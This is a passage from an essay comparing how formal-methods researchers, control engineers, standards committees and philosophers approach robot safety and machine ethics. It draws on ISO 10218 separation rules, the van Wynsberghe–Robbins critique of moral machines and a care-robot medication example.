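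Researchers in formal methods want proofs that can serve as evidence for certification, and they publish at specialised meetings, including a conference on runtime verification that began in 2006. British public research funding supported Luckcuck and colleagues through three centres for robots in hazardous environments, where a regulator may have to approve a machine. They found that regulators care more about the evidence of safety than about the method behind it, so a good set of braking tests may satisfy an inspector as well as a proof in temporal logic.

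Control engineers have to satisfy factory owners as well as inspectors. Himmelsbach and colleagues wrote that safety measures had made collaborative robots inefficient, and that this inefficiency made companies less willing to accept them. These engineers therefore want a robot to keep its distance and still finish its work on time. The laser-scanner study likewise compared safety layouts by cost, cycle time and use of space. This helps explain why these engineers express rules as speeds and distances, the quantities their controllers already use.

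The revision of ISO 10218 took nearly eight years and involved hundreds of experts, according to OEM Magazine (2025). Companies that sell robots took part. *Warning! Explicit Content*, an insider's account in Machine Design from Teradyne, which owns the robot maker Universal Robots, welcomes the more explicit requirements because manufacturers can then compare the safety of their products on the same basis. A standards committee needs rules that competitors can agree on and that a test laboratory can check. The formula for separation meets both needs, unlike Asimov's phrase "allow a human being to come to harm".

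Tolmeijer and colleagues described a similar division within machine ethics, in which clusters of scholars confirm their own members' assumptions and seldom communicate with clusters that hold different views. Their survey also had some Swiss defence funding. A formula for stopping distance is also much easier to write than a definition of harm, so different funders and journals probably don't explain everything.

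### Should anyone build moral machines?

The philosophers Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argued in 2019 that the researchers had not given a good reason for their project. Their paper, *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, rejects all the usual justifications, including that such machines are inevitable, that they would prevent harm, that the public would trust them and that they might reason better than people do. On harm, they replied that a dangerous machine needs to be safe, but that safety doesn't require moral reasoning. For example, a lawnmower can cut out when somebody lets go of the handle without reasoning about ethics. They also thought that calling a machine "moral" encourages people to expect more of it than it can deliver. They proposed a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

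Several of the researchers whose work they had criticised, including the Andersons and Winfield, replied in a joint paper the same year. In a later, longer reply, *Making Moral Machines*, Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan concluded that there are strong reasons to go on developing such machines responsibly, and that it is more useful to ask which kinds are appropriate in which settings than to accept or reject them all. Tolmeijer and colleagues add that keeping a machine from acting is also a moral choice, because people lose whatever good it would have done. Their example is self-driving cars that could prevent accidents.

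The factory example supports van Wynsberghe and Robbins's argument, because the separation rule protects workers without any concept of duty or harm. Better brakes would improve that protection more than ethical reasoning would. Their argument is weaker for the Andersons' robot, whose patient may refuse her medicine. Keeping the robot 1.19 metres away from her doesn't determine whether it should accept the refusal, remind her again later or notify a doctor, and the robot can't avoid that choice by doing nothing.

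Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could reply that people should make that decision in advance and the robot should carry it out. The designers of SLEEC rules try to do this, and it is a reasonable way to keep people responsible. It also makes part of the dispute about labels, because a company could comply with the moratorium by removing the word "ethical" from its brochure without changing the program. Somebody would still have to decide how many missed doses justify a call to the doctor.
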